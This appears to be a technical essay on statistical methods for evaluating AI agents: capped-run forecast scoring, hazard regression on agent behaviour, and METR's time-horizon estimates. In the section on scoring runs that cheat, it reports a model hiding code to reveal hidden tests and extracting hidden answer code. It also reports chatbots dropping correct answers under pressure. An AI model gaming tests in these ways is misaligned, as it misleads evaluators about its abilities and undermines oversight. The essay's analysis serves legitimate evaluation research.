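Some agents report at every step how likely they are to succeed. If these forecasts are accurate, a user could rely on them to decide when to step in. Raghu and colleagues' Trajectory Proper Score grades the whole series of forecasts. In its main version, a forecast F scores ln F if the run succeeds and ln(1 − F) if it fails, and the overall score is an average over the steps that gives early steps more weight. A perfect score is zero, and an agent does best on average by reporting its true chance of success.

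A capped run has no outcome to grade against. The exact solution uses q, the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued from the point where it stopped. Each forecast then earns

q × ln F + (1 − q) × ln(1 − F)

With a forecast of 0.3 and a q of 0.24, this is −0.56.

Because q is usually unknown, Raghu and colleagues also offer a shortcut that sets it to zero and treats every capped run as a failure. The same forecast then scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, which is a better score only because the run was cut off.

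They prove that the shortcut rewards agents for forecasting the chance of success before the run is stopped, rather than the chance of eventual success. Suppose that out of 100 runs that look the same at step 5, 40 succeed within the cap, 30 fail within it and 30 reach it, and that 10 of those last 30 would have succeeded later. The chance of eventual success is 50%, but the shortcut gives the best average score to an agent that forecasts 40%. That is the right answer if the budget is part of the task, but otherwise the shortcut penalises an agent for honestly forecasting 50%.

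On WebShop, using Gemma 4 31B, the score for the 163 completed runs was −0.816. Adding the 145 capped runs and counting them as failures raised it to −0.657, roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the recorded outcomes from 44% to 52%. The score rose even though the forecasts were no better. After a statistical correction for overconfidence, most forecasts were below one half, and counting unfinished runs as failures raises the score of low forecasts. A different measure of confidence, which averaged above one half, lost about two points when the capped runs were counted the same way.

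Raghu and colleagues estimated q directly for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. Of 2,000 runs, 458 reached a seven-step cap. They took 100 of these, restarted each up to ten times from the point where it had stopped, and kept the 87 that produced at least five usable results. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded (95% interval 15% to 33%). About 68% of the stopped runs did not succeed in any continuation, while 23% succeeded in more than half. The capped runs scored −0.469 with the shortcut and −0.574 with the estimated q.

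A run that fails about nine continuations in a row could still succeed, since an agent with a 25% chance of success on each continuation would fail that many in a row about 8% of the time. But the split shows that "capped" runs include both some that were nearly done and some that were stuck.

In these figures, the success rate also depends on how capped runs are counted. Of the 1,529 completed HotpotQA runs, 58% succeeded. Counting the 458 capped runs as failures lowers the rate to 45%. If 24% of the capped runs would have succeeded with more time, the rate is about 50%. Leaving the capped runs out gives 58%, the figure furthest from that estimate, because it assumes they would have succeeded as often as the completed ones.

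### When most misses are unfinished runs

Adeniji and colleagues varied the step and token limits. They tested nemotron-3-ultra and gpt-oss-120b on 30 of the arithmetic problems, with limits of 25, 50 or 150 steps and 1,024 or 4,096 tokens per turn. They ran each problem three times under each of the six combinations, for a total of 540 runs per model.

Nemotron-3-ultra got 469 of 540 runs right. In 59 of the 71 misses it never gave an answer, and in the other 12 its answer was wrong. It was right in 87% of all runs but in 97.5% of those where it answered. Adeniji and colleagues describe the 59 as runs stopped by a limit, but their count also includes runs in which the model stopped on its own without answering. In their larger test of 1,000 runs, 79 of Nemotron's runs reached the step limit. Another 49 ended without an answer while steps remained, so a higher step limit would not have changed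 how they ended.

It would be natural to conclude that the model needed more steps, but the experiment gives little support for that:

| Step limit | Correct, 1,024 tokens per turn | Unfinished | Correct, 4,096 tokens per turn | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 of 90 | 13 | 82 of 90 | 6 |
| 50 | 75 of 90 | 13 | 78 of 90 | 10 |
| 150 | 79 of 90 | 9 | 80 of 90 | 8 |

Allowing six times as many steps produced four more correct answers out of 90 with the smaller token limit and two fewer with the larger one. In some runs, the model looped, calling the calculator over a hundred times for a single word problem. The differences between settings were no larger than those between repetitions of the same setting. With 50 steps and 1,024 tokens, nemotron got 21 of 30 right the first time and 27 of 30 in both repeats. If each setting had been run only once, the budget would have appeared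 to have an effect that was mostly chance. Gpt-oss-120b nearly always finished, and its scores hardly changed with the limits.

Unfinished runs account for most of nemotron's misses, but the step limits do not explain most of those runs. More steps could still help slightly, since 90 runs per setting can't rule out a gain of a few points. Restarting the stopped runs, as Raghu and colleagues did, would test this more directly than repeating whole tasks under a higher limit, because every additional run would begin where the limit took effect.

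## Failure risk turn by turn in controlled interactions

A survival curve shows how many runs are left at each step, but not why some fail sooner. To find out why, an analyst can fit a regression that compares runs under different conditions at the same step. Researchers have done this in two controlled settings. In one, agents could end a run early by taking a small reward. In the other, a scripted user kept challenging a chatbot's correct answers. Both settings are short and artificial, but it is easy to record when a run stops or fails.

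### Turning a coefficient into a probability

Discrete-time hazard regression starts by splitting every run into one row per step. A run that fails at step 3 becomes three rows, with the outcomes 0, 0 and 1. A run that an outage stops at step 12 contributes 12 zeros and nothing more, so right-censored runs need no special treatment as long as the stop was unrelated to the risk. An ordinary logistic regression on all the rows then estimates

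logit h(t) = α(t) + Xβ

Logit h is the natural logarithm of the odds, h/(1 − h). α(t) is a separate baseline for each step, so the risk can rise and fall in any pattern. X represents the conditions of the run, such as the model and its instructions, and β is the effect of each condition on the log odds.

Bogdanov and colleagues fitted this model to their 20-step test. For agents told to act as a child rather than an adult, β was 2.157, which multiplies the odds of taking the small reward by exp(2.157) = 8.65. If the adult agent's risk at some step is 1%, its odds are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. The child agent's odds are then 8.65 × 0.0101 = 0.0874, and its risk is 0.0874/1.0874, or 8.0%. If both risks stayed the same for 20 steps, the agent would never take the small reward in 82% of adult runs and 19% of child runs.

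An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the risk is small. If the adult's risk were 20%, the same odds ratio of 8.65 would put the child's risk at 68%, which is 3.4 times as high.

### Cox regression, stretched time and mean survival

Cox regression multiplies the hazard itself instead of the odds:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(Xβ)

The analyst can estimate β without knowing the baseline hazard h₀(t), because the method compares each run that fails with the other runs still at risk at that moment. If two runs are left and one has three times the hazard of the other, the one with the higher hazard has a 3/(3 + 1) = 75% chance of failing next, whatever the baseline.

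The factor exp(β) is the hazard ratio. Basic Cox regression assumes proportional hazards, which means this ratio stays the same throughout the run. The assumption fails for the two invented agents with equal success rates, because Agent A's hazard is 20 times Agent B's in the first five steps and about a twentieth of it in the last five. A single hazard ratio would average these values and be wrong for both periods. Analysts often check the assumption with Schoenfeld residuals, which show whether the estimated effect changes over time.

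Accelerated failure time models describe a condition's effect as stretching or shrinking time:

log T = μ + σε

The conditions change μ, and ε is random noise with a chosen distribution. Adding 0.69 to μ doubles every survival time, so a median of four turns becomes eight. If survival times follow a Weibull distribution, the model is also a proportional-hazards model. With a Weibull shape parameter of 1.5, doubling all the times multiplies the hazard at every moment by 2 to the power −1.5, or 0.35. With log-normal or log-logistic times, the hazard ratio changes during the run.

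The restricted mean survival time up to step τ is the sum S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1), and it does not depend on these assumptions. If each failure comes at the end of its five-step block, Agent A lasts an average of 13.25 of the 20 steps and Agent B lasts 19.15, although both succeed half the time. The measure also works when most runs never fail and the survival curve has no median.

### One marshmallow now or two later

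Bogdanov and colleagues modelled their test on the Stanford marshmallow experiment with children. At each step, the agent had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". It earned a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for waiting to the end.

The conditions combined four ages (child, adult, senior or none given), four levels of appetite (craving, liking, neutral or none given), two levels of visibility (working alone or seeing what other agents chose) and two rules for a self-questioning tool (required or optional). Testing these 64 conditions on eight models gave 512 combinations and 84,540 runs.

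Some of the published summary figures disagree. The study reports that 17.6% of runs ended in a claim, but 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs is 16.6%. The higher figure matches an average over the 512 combinations that weights each combination equally, regardless of its number of runs.

The study also reports a median time to claim of about 17 steps, which is probably an average of the medians from the separate combinations, with runs that never claimed counted at the limit. It can't be the median of the survival curve, which never falls to one half because more than 80% of runs lasted to the end. The text describes it as the median among the runs that ended in a claim, but that conflicts with the restricted mean of 16.47 steps. If 82.45% of runs lasted 19 steps, they contribute 15.67 steps to that mean, and the other 17.55% contribute the remaining 0.81, or about 4.6 steps each. If half of those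 runs had waited 17 steps, their average would be at least 8.5.

### When agents claimed, and under which conditions

The risk was highest at the first decision, where about 6.2% of runs ended. The totals imply an average risk of about 0.7% at each later step. More than a third of all claims came at the first decision.

This pooled pattern hides large differences between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral-Small had an early peak and a late rise. The grouping is rough, since the study puts Qwen3-235B with the flat models in one place and with the early-spike models in another.

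The odds ratios below compare the risk of claiming at the same step, with the other conditions held fixed. The Gemini column comes from *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, which used 19,200 runs of that model alone.

| Comparison | Eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child, compared with adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior, compared with adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
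| Likes sweets, compared with craves them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral, compared with craves them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Required self-questioning, compared with optional | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Working alone, compared with seeing others | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The two columns are probably not independent, because the same Gemini runs seem to appear in both. Both studies report 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of Gemini claims.

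Seeing other agents made no measurable difference across the eight models (p = 0.51), but it raised the risk for Gemini. The practical effect on Gemini was small, with 76.3% of agents waiting to the end when working alone and 75.4% when they could see others. An odds ratio of 0.78 is consistent with a gap of less than one percentage point because many of the personas hardly ever claimed. If the risk at a step is 0.1%, multiplying its odds by 0.78 lowers the risk by about 0.02 percentage points.

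Requiring the agent to question itself made claiming slightly more likely, although it was meant to help. The self-questioning tool only lets the agent ask itself a question before deciding and has no effect on the task, so the result is weak evidence about tools that return new information.

The personas matter far more, so it is doubtful that claiming is a failure at all. The rules allowed agents to eat the marshmallow at any time, and an agent told to be a child who craves sweets may be following its instructions when it eats at once. When the researchers removed both the ages and the appetites, nearly all runs lasted to the end. The test therefore mainly measures how strongly a persona competes with a larger reward, and models resolve that conflict differently. In one published example, a Qwen3-235B agent playing a craving child waited to the end, while a GPT-4o mini agent playing an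 adult with no strong appetite claimed at step 17.

A user who wants faithful role-play might prefer the agent that eats. The evaluator would have to tell the agent that waiting takes priority over the persona before counting claiming as a failure.

### The reasons agents gave

Agents wrote out their thoughts before claiming. Bogdanov and colleagues used a language model to sort these thoughts into seven kinds of reason, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200 (kappa = 0.83).

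| Main reason given | Steps 0–5 | Steps 14–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Weighing costs and benefits | – | 42.4% |
| Fatigue | – | 19.7% |

Across all steps, impulse accounted for 37.4% of claims, cost and benefit for 34.4%, and fatigue for 10.6%. Being able to see others changed the reasons agents gave but hardly changed the pooled risk. Agents that could see others cited them in 5.0% of their claims, while agents working alone never did and mentioned fatigue more often (13.4% compared with 7.7%).

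Language models don't get tired while waiting for a marshmallow. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the way people write about self-control, or that the task makes some reasons more natural at certain times. For example, an agent can't give a long wait as its reason at step 1.

The mix of agents also changes over the run. Agents playing children mostly cited impulse (53.8%), while agents playing seniors mostly weighed costs and benefits (63.8%). If agents playing children tend to claim first, the reasons given will shift over the run even if no agent's thinking changes as it waits. To separate these explanations, an analyst would have to compare early and late claims by the same model with the same persona.

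The study also found that claims with more elaborate reasoning contradicted themselves more often. Contradictions appeared in 0.43% of the claims that used words such as "because", "if" and "but" the least, and in 1.89% of those that used them the most. The correlation is only 0.04, and the sample contains only agents that claimed, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes an agent more likely to claim. The measure counts mentioning both options as a contradiction, and an agent that writes "but" is more likely to mention both.

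### Correct answers under pressure

In controlled interactions, the event being measured is more clearly a failure. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation began with one of 700 questions, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct. A scripted user then sent up to eight challenges. Some were mild, such as "Are you sure?", while others were rude, claimed expert knowledge or proposed a particular wrong answer. The researchers counted the first incorrect answer as the event and treated conversations that stayed correct for all eight turns as right-censored.

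A model might correct its first wrong answer a turn later. That first error also partly reflects the model's initial knowledge, since a model that guessed the right answer has less basis for keeping it than one that worked it out.

Li and colleagues tested whether the risk of failure depends on how much the meaning of the messages changes during a conversation. They converted each message into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured "drift" as one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors. Drift is zero when the vectors point in the same direction.

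| Kind of drift | Hazard ratio, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Between one user message and the next | about 1.2 to 4.6 |
| Between the conversation so far and the new message | about 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Total drift between messages so far | about 0.2 to 0.8 |

A sudden change between messages was associated with a higher risk of a wrong answer, most strongly for GPT-4o (4.6) and least for Gemini 2.5 (1.2). A larger total change across messages was associated with a lower risk. Li and colleagues suggest that models that get through several shifts without a wrong answer may have adapted to them.

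The follow-ups, however, came from eight fixed templates in which only the proposed wrong answer varied, so the drift between two messages depends mostly on which two templates were used. When "Are you sure?" is followed by a message that falsely agrees with a wrong answer, the second message may raise the risk of failure because it is misleading, even if the distance between the messages has no effect. Comparing the same template after different predecessors would help to separate the effect of drift from that of the message itself.

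The lower failure risk at higher total drift could also be a selection effect. By turn 6, many of the conversations vulnerable to large shifts have already failed, so those that remain after large shifts may have been less likely to fail from the start. Li and colleagues also describe conversations in the top quarter of total drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones. This is the opposite of the protective effect, and it could be consistent with the hazard ratios only if the groups also differed in other ways, such as the model or the difficulty of the question.

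The proportional hazards assumption did not hold for drift between messages, the most important measure (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the one that let the effect of this drift differ by language model). Its hazard ratios are therefore averages over turns at which its effect differed, and the p-values don't show whether that difference was large enough to matter. The result for drift from the earlier conversation was borderline, and there was no clear violation for total drift.

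### How well the models predicted failure

Li and colleagues compared their models on conversations they had not used for fitting. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the conversation that fails first, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

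| Model | C-index | Average Brier score | Brier score at turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, simpler version | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.446 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal accelerated failure time | 0.872 | 0.180 | 0.000 |
| Random survival forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.845 | 0.190 | 0.084 |

All the models ranked conversations well, with only small differences between them. The Brier scores are harder to believe. Forecasting 50% for every conversation would score 0.25, and the Cox model did worse than that even though it ranked 86% of pairs correctly. The log-normal model's score of 0.000 means that it was almost certain and almost always right at turn 8, which is implausible with 12 simple inputs. One possible explanation is that the scoring left out the conversations that never failed. All the others had failed by turn 8, so a model that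 predicted failure for every conversation would then get a perfect score.

The accelerated failure time models may have outperformed the Cox models because they were given different information. The Cox models used drift turn by turn, while the accelerated failure time models used summaries of each conversation. If those summaries stop at the first wrong answer, they contain some information about when it happened, because total drift keeps growing for as long as a conversation lasts. Li and colleagues instead credit the models' freedom from the proportional-hazards assumption, but that explanation is less likely because the Weibull version, which did best on the C-index, makes that assumption too.

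The inputs included the subject, the difficulty of the question and the identity of the chatbot. A model could rank most pairs correctly from those alone, so a C-index of 0.874 doesn't show that it can detect when a conversation is going wrong.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) analysed 3,492 coding-agent runs in which seven models tried to fix real software issues. They scored predictors of failure by AUROC, the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run gets the higher predicted risk. A score based only on how many other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. Predictors that used the run's first 20 steps reached about 0.62, and adding them to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve prediction.

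*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that assigns each attempt its task's failure rate scores 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.50 among attempts at the same task, because those attempts all get the same prediction. Across several collections of repeated runs, monitors that predicted failure early in a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. In replays with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the within-task score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

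Li and colleagues report that a monitor based on their method flags most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer. To show that the monitor detects trouble in the conversation itself, they would need to run the same model on the same question repeatedly and test whether the monitor distinguishes failing attempts from successful ones.

### From marshmallows to agents with tools

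Neither setting resembles a long agent run. The marshmallow agents had two possible actions, neither of which changed what they faced later. The chatbots had no tools, and their conversations ended after eight challenges. A flat risk over 20 steps is no evidence about the risk at step 200, when an agent may have lost track of its early instructions or be working from its own earlier mistakes.

Most of the models are also old. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models may have quite different hazards. The best agents on Vending-Bench, for example, no longer decline over a run.

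The regressions can be fitted to agents that use real tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, fitted Cox models to an agent that searched the web to answer medical exam questions. Their event was a success, the first turn at which the agent's answer was correct. To see what happened when a search turned up a page containing both the exam question and its answer, they used an indicator that switched from 0 to 1 at that turn, so the model used only what had happened up to that point.

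Finding the answer raised the hazard of a correct response on all six question sets, by a factor of 2.2 to 8.9. The largest estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 2.5 to 32) because only five turns in that set exposed an answer. On MedQA, where 39 turns did, the factor was 4.2 (interval 2.9 to 6.1).

A hazard ratio doesn't establish a cause. When search results merely included a site linked to the benchmark, the hazard of a correct answer was lower on five of the six sets, by more than half on one. Seeing such a link is unlikely to make an agent worse at answering medical questions. The agent may search more when it doesn't know the answer, and so come across these sites more often on the questions it finds hardest.

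## The 50% time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an agent's predicted chance of success is one half. METR estimates it using only these task lengths and whether each attempt succeeded, whereas the hazard models for marshmallow-eating agents and medical searches follow each run turn by turn.

### From success rates to a horizon

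For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. The log odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time, t, increases:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, and the fit gives each agent its own h and β. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls with length, since doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^β. Solving for t instead gives the horizon at any other success rate:

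t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a fitted 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The first is about ten times the second, and 4^(1/β) is about ten when β is 0.6. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
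|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

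The predictions are averages over tasks. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by the agent's chance of success on a randomly chosen task of a given length, so its chance on any particular task may be much higher or lower than predicted.

### Task families and the bootstrap

METR usually runs each agent six to eight times on each task, then chooses the h and β that make the observed success rates most likely. Some of the 228 tasks closely resemble each other, so METR groups all the tasks into 79 families of up to 20. Each task has a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task counts for one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

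The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new set of tasks. Each repetition draws 79 families at random from the original 79, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, then refits the curve to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

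For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ends. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. (The 14.5 hours probably predates a correction that METR made in March.)

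Estimates also changed when METR revised the task suite in January 2026, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228 and changing or removing some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

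Time horizon estimates can differ even when the tasks are identical. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 122 minutes with its old evaluation software and 164 minutes with the new, although the model's task scores did not differ significantly between the two.

### Why the curve is not a survival curve

The fitted curve gives the estimated success rate for tasks of each length. It falls from near 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer, and its formula is the survival function of a log-logistic distribution with a median of h. However, it does not describe progress within a single task. Opus 4.6's estimated success rate on one-hour tasks is 82%, which does not imply that 82% of its runs on a 12-hour task are still on track after the first hour's worth of work.

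The data don't show how much of the work was sound when a run went wrong. Each task has one length, so a run on a 12-hour task contributes a single pass or fail at 12 hours. The 82% comes from different tasks, which take an hour in total.

An analyst could still treat human time as a clock and let T be the time on it when a run fails. A success on a four-hour task then shows only that T is more than four hours, and a failure shows only that it is four hours or less. Statisticians call this current status data, because each subject is inspected once. They can estimate a survival curve from it if the subjects inspected at different times are alike. For agents, this would require the first hour of a 12-hour task to carry the same risk of failure as a whole one-hour task. The half-life reading of these data needs a similar assumption.

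A survival curve can never rise, but an agent's success rate across different tasks can rise with task length if the longer tasks happen to suit the agent better. For this reason, some alternatives to the logistic curve that METR has tried do not have to fall everywhere.

### Other curves through the same results

In the March 2026 note that measured the noise in human times, Alexander Barry of METR also tested how much the horizon depends on the choice of curve. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. The penalty for each failure is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to it, so a failure assigned a 0.1% chance adds ten times the penalty of one assigned a 50% chance. To reduce these penalties, the fit flattens the whole curve.

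A flatter curve gives strong agents a longer 50% horizon. Most of the tasks are shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon, so the data mainly determine the left side of the curve, and a gentler slope from there reaches 50% later. When Barry counted all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

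METR had earlier made the curves too flat by mistake, because its software included a regularization term that penalised steep slopes. The error raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting it on 3 March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Barry then tried about ten alternatives. One multiplies the predicted chance of success by 0.995, so even the easiest task has some chance of failure. Another gives every agent the same slope. Others use thicker-tailed curves, a Weibull survival curve, or smoothing that assumes no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

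Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The common slope predicted best, and the original logistic, the Weibull and several others did about equally well. This is some reason to prefer the common slope's estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, about 8 hours 20 minutes, to the estimate of 12 hours. Both lie well inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours.

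### When the task lengths are wrong

The standard fit treats every human time as exact, although noise probably makes the longest recorded times too long. Barry first tested the effect of this by capping task lengths at 8 hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some remained above 8 hours, so inflated times for the longest tasks do not fully explain the long horizons.

He also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more random error to the task lengths, refits the curve, and measures how the horizon changes. For Opus 4.6, adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the 50% horizon by roughly 56% on average. Dividing the original 12-hour horizon by the same factor gives an estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes for noise-free data. But the effect of the added noise ranged from nothing to a 150% increase, and Barry cannot rule out a true correction anywhere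 from 0 to 60%.

Opus 4.6's estimates change as follows, with some values worked back from rounded percentages:

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every agent | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Same slope, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
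| Weibull curve, corrected for noise | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

The three curves corrected for noise give nearly the same 50% horizon, which suggests that errors in the task lengths cause much of the apparent disagreement over the curve.

The drop on private tasks has a different cause. About 15% of the suite is public, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

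METR drops failed human attempts from its estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking them into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If this increase and Barry's 36% reduction for noise simply multiplied, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 6 to 18% below METR's 12 hours. Both corrections are rough, so this only shows that they could largely cancel.

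Errors in human times have less effect on the growth rate. If every recorded time were half the true one, correcting them would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. He could not test the effect if METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. That would make the long tasks' times too short relative to the rest, and could change the growth rate.

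### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All these curves relate success directly to human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating how hard each task is for AI. Their main model uses item-response theory, a method developed for exams, in which each student has an ability and each question a difficulty. An AI system's log odds of success on a task depend on the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. The model estimates these abilities and difficulties from the results, while also fitting a curve that converts human time into average difficulty and can bend but not fall as tasks get longer.

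The curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in METR's suite that take a person 20 minutes probably just happen to be about as hard for AI as those that take 3. This explanation is simpler than reading the curve as a survival curve, which would mean that agents almost never fail between the second minute of work and the thirtieth.

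In this range of task lengths, small gains in ability greatly increase the horizon. Suppose an agent solves 50% of 4-minute tasks and 46% of 15-minute tasks. If its success rate rises by four percentage points on both, its horizon nearly quadruples, from 4 minutes to 15. If success fell as steeply with task length as it does for Opus 4.6, it would drop from 50% to 31% over the same range, so the same increase in horizon would require a gain of 19 points. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

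They tested their main model and a simpler version with the same kind of flexible curve on task families left out of the fit. Both had better average scores than the common-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the difference could not be distinguished from zero, and for the strongest, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore matters more for tracing progress in the GPT-4 era than for comparing current models.

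METR's published horizons matched the new model's ability estimates almost perfectly once Nguyen and Fithian rescaled those estimates (R² = 0.996), but they matched the new model's time horizons less closely. METR's figures are therefore a good index of ability on the whole suite, even where their value in minutes is doubtful. The exponential trend is also a real pattern in the estimates, since the fit does not use release dates. But no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and beyond that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten again or become much steeper.

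### Scoring runs that cheat

An agent can pass a task's automatic tests without doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for runs where this happened. Several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. A run in which the agent cheated normally counts as a failure.

In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

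| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It thought GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

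Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often an agent completes tasks as instructed. But it may underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the agent credit for finding loopholes that may not exist in a real job.

Discarding the runs that cheated has the same weakness as dropping interrupted runs, because it assumes that they would otherwise have done as well as honest runs on similar tasks. On several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, discarding left no runs to reweight. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give better evidence than any way of rescoring the old runs. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

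### Measuring beyond 16 hours

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on its 228-task suite are unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but people have to be paid to do them. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The evaluations cover abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended than those in the original suite and far longer, based on estimates of how long people would need. Some of the added tasks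 require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure longer time horizons, but estimates of how long those tasks take people are noisy. Scores on open-ended tasks may also depend on how the work is graded. METR has found that agents score substantially lower when people assess their work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

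Companies have begun to publish their agents' success rates on internal work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. These rates would put the 50% horizon on this work below about four hours, well short of the 11.3 hours that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol even when it counted cheating as failure.

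A November commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success. It estimates a horizon of about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's scale using a general index of AI capability are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The commentary concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do on real research.

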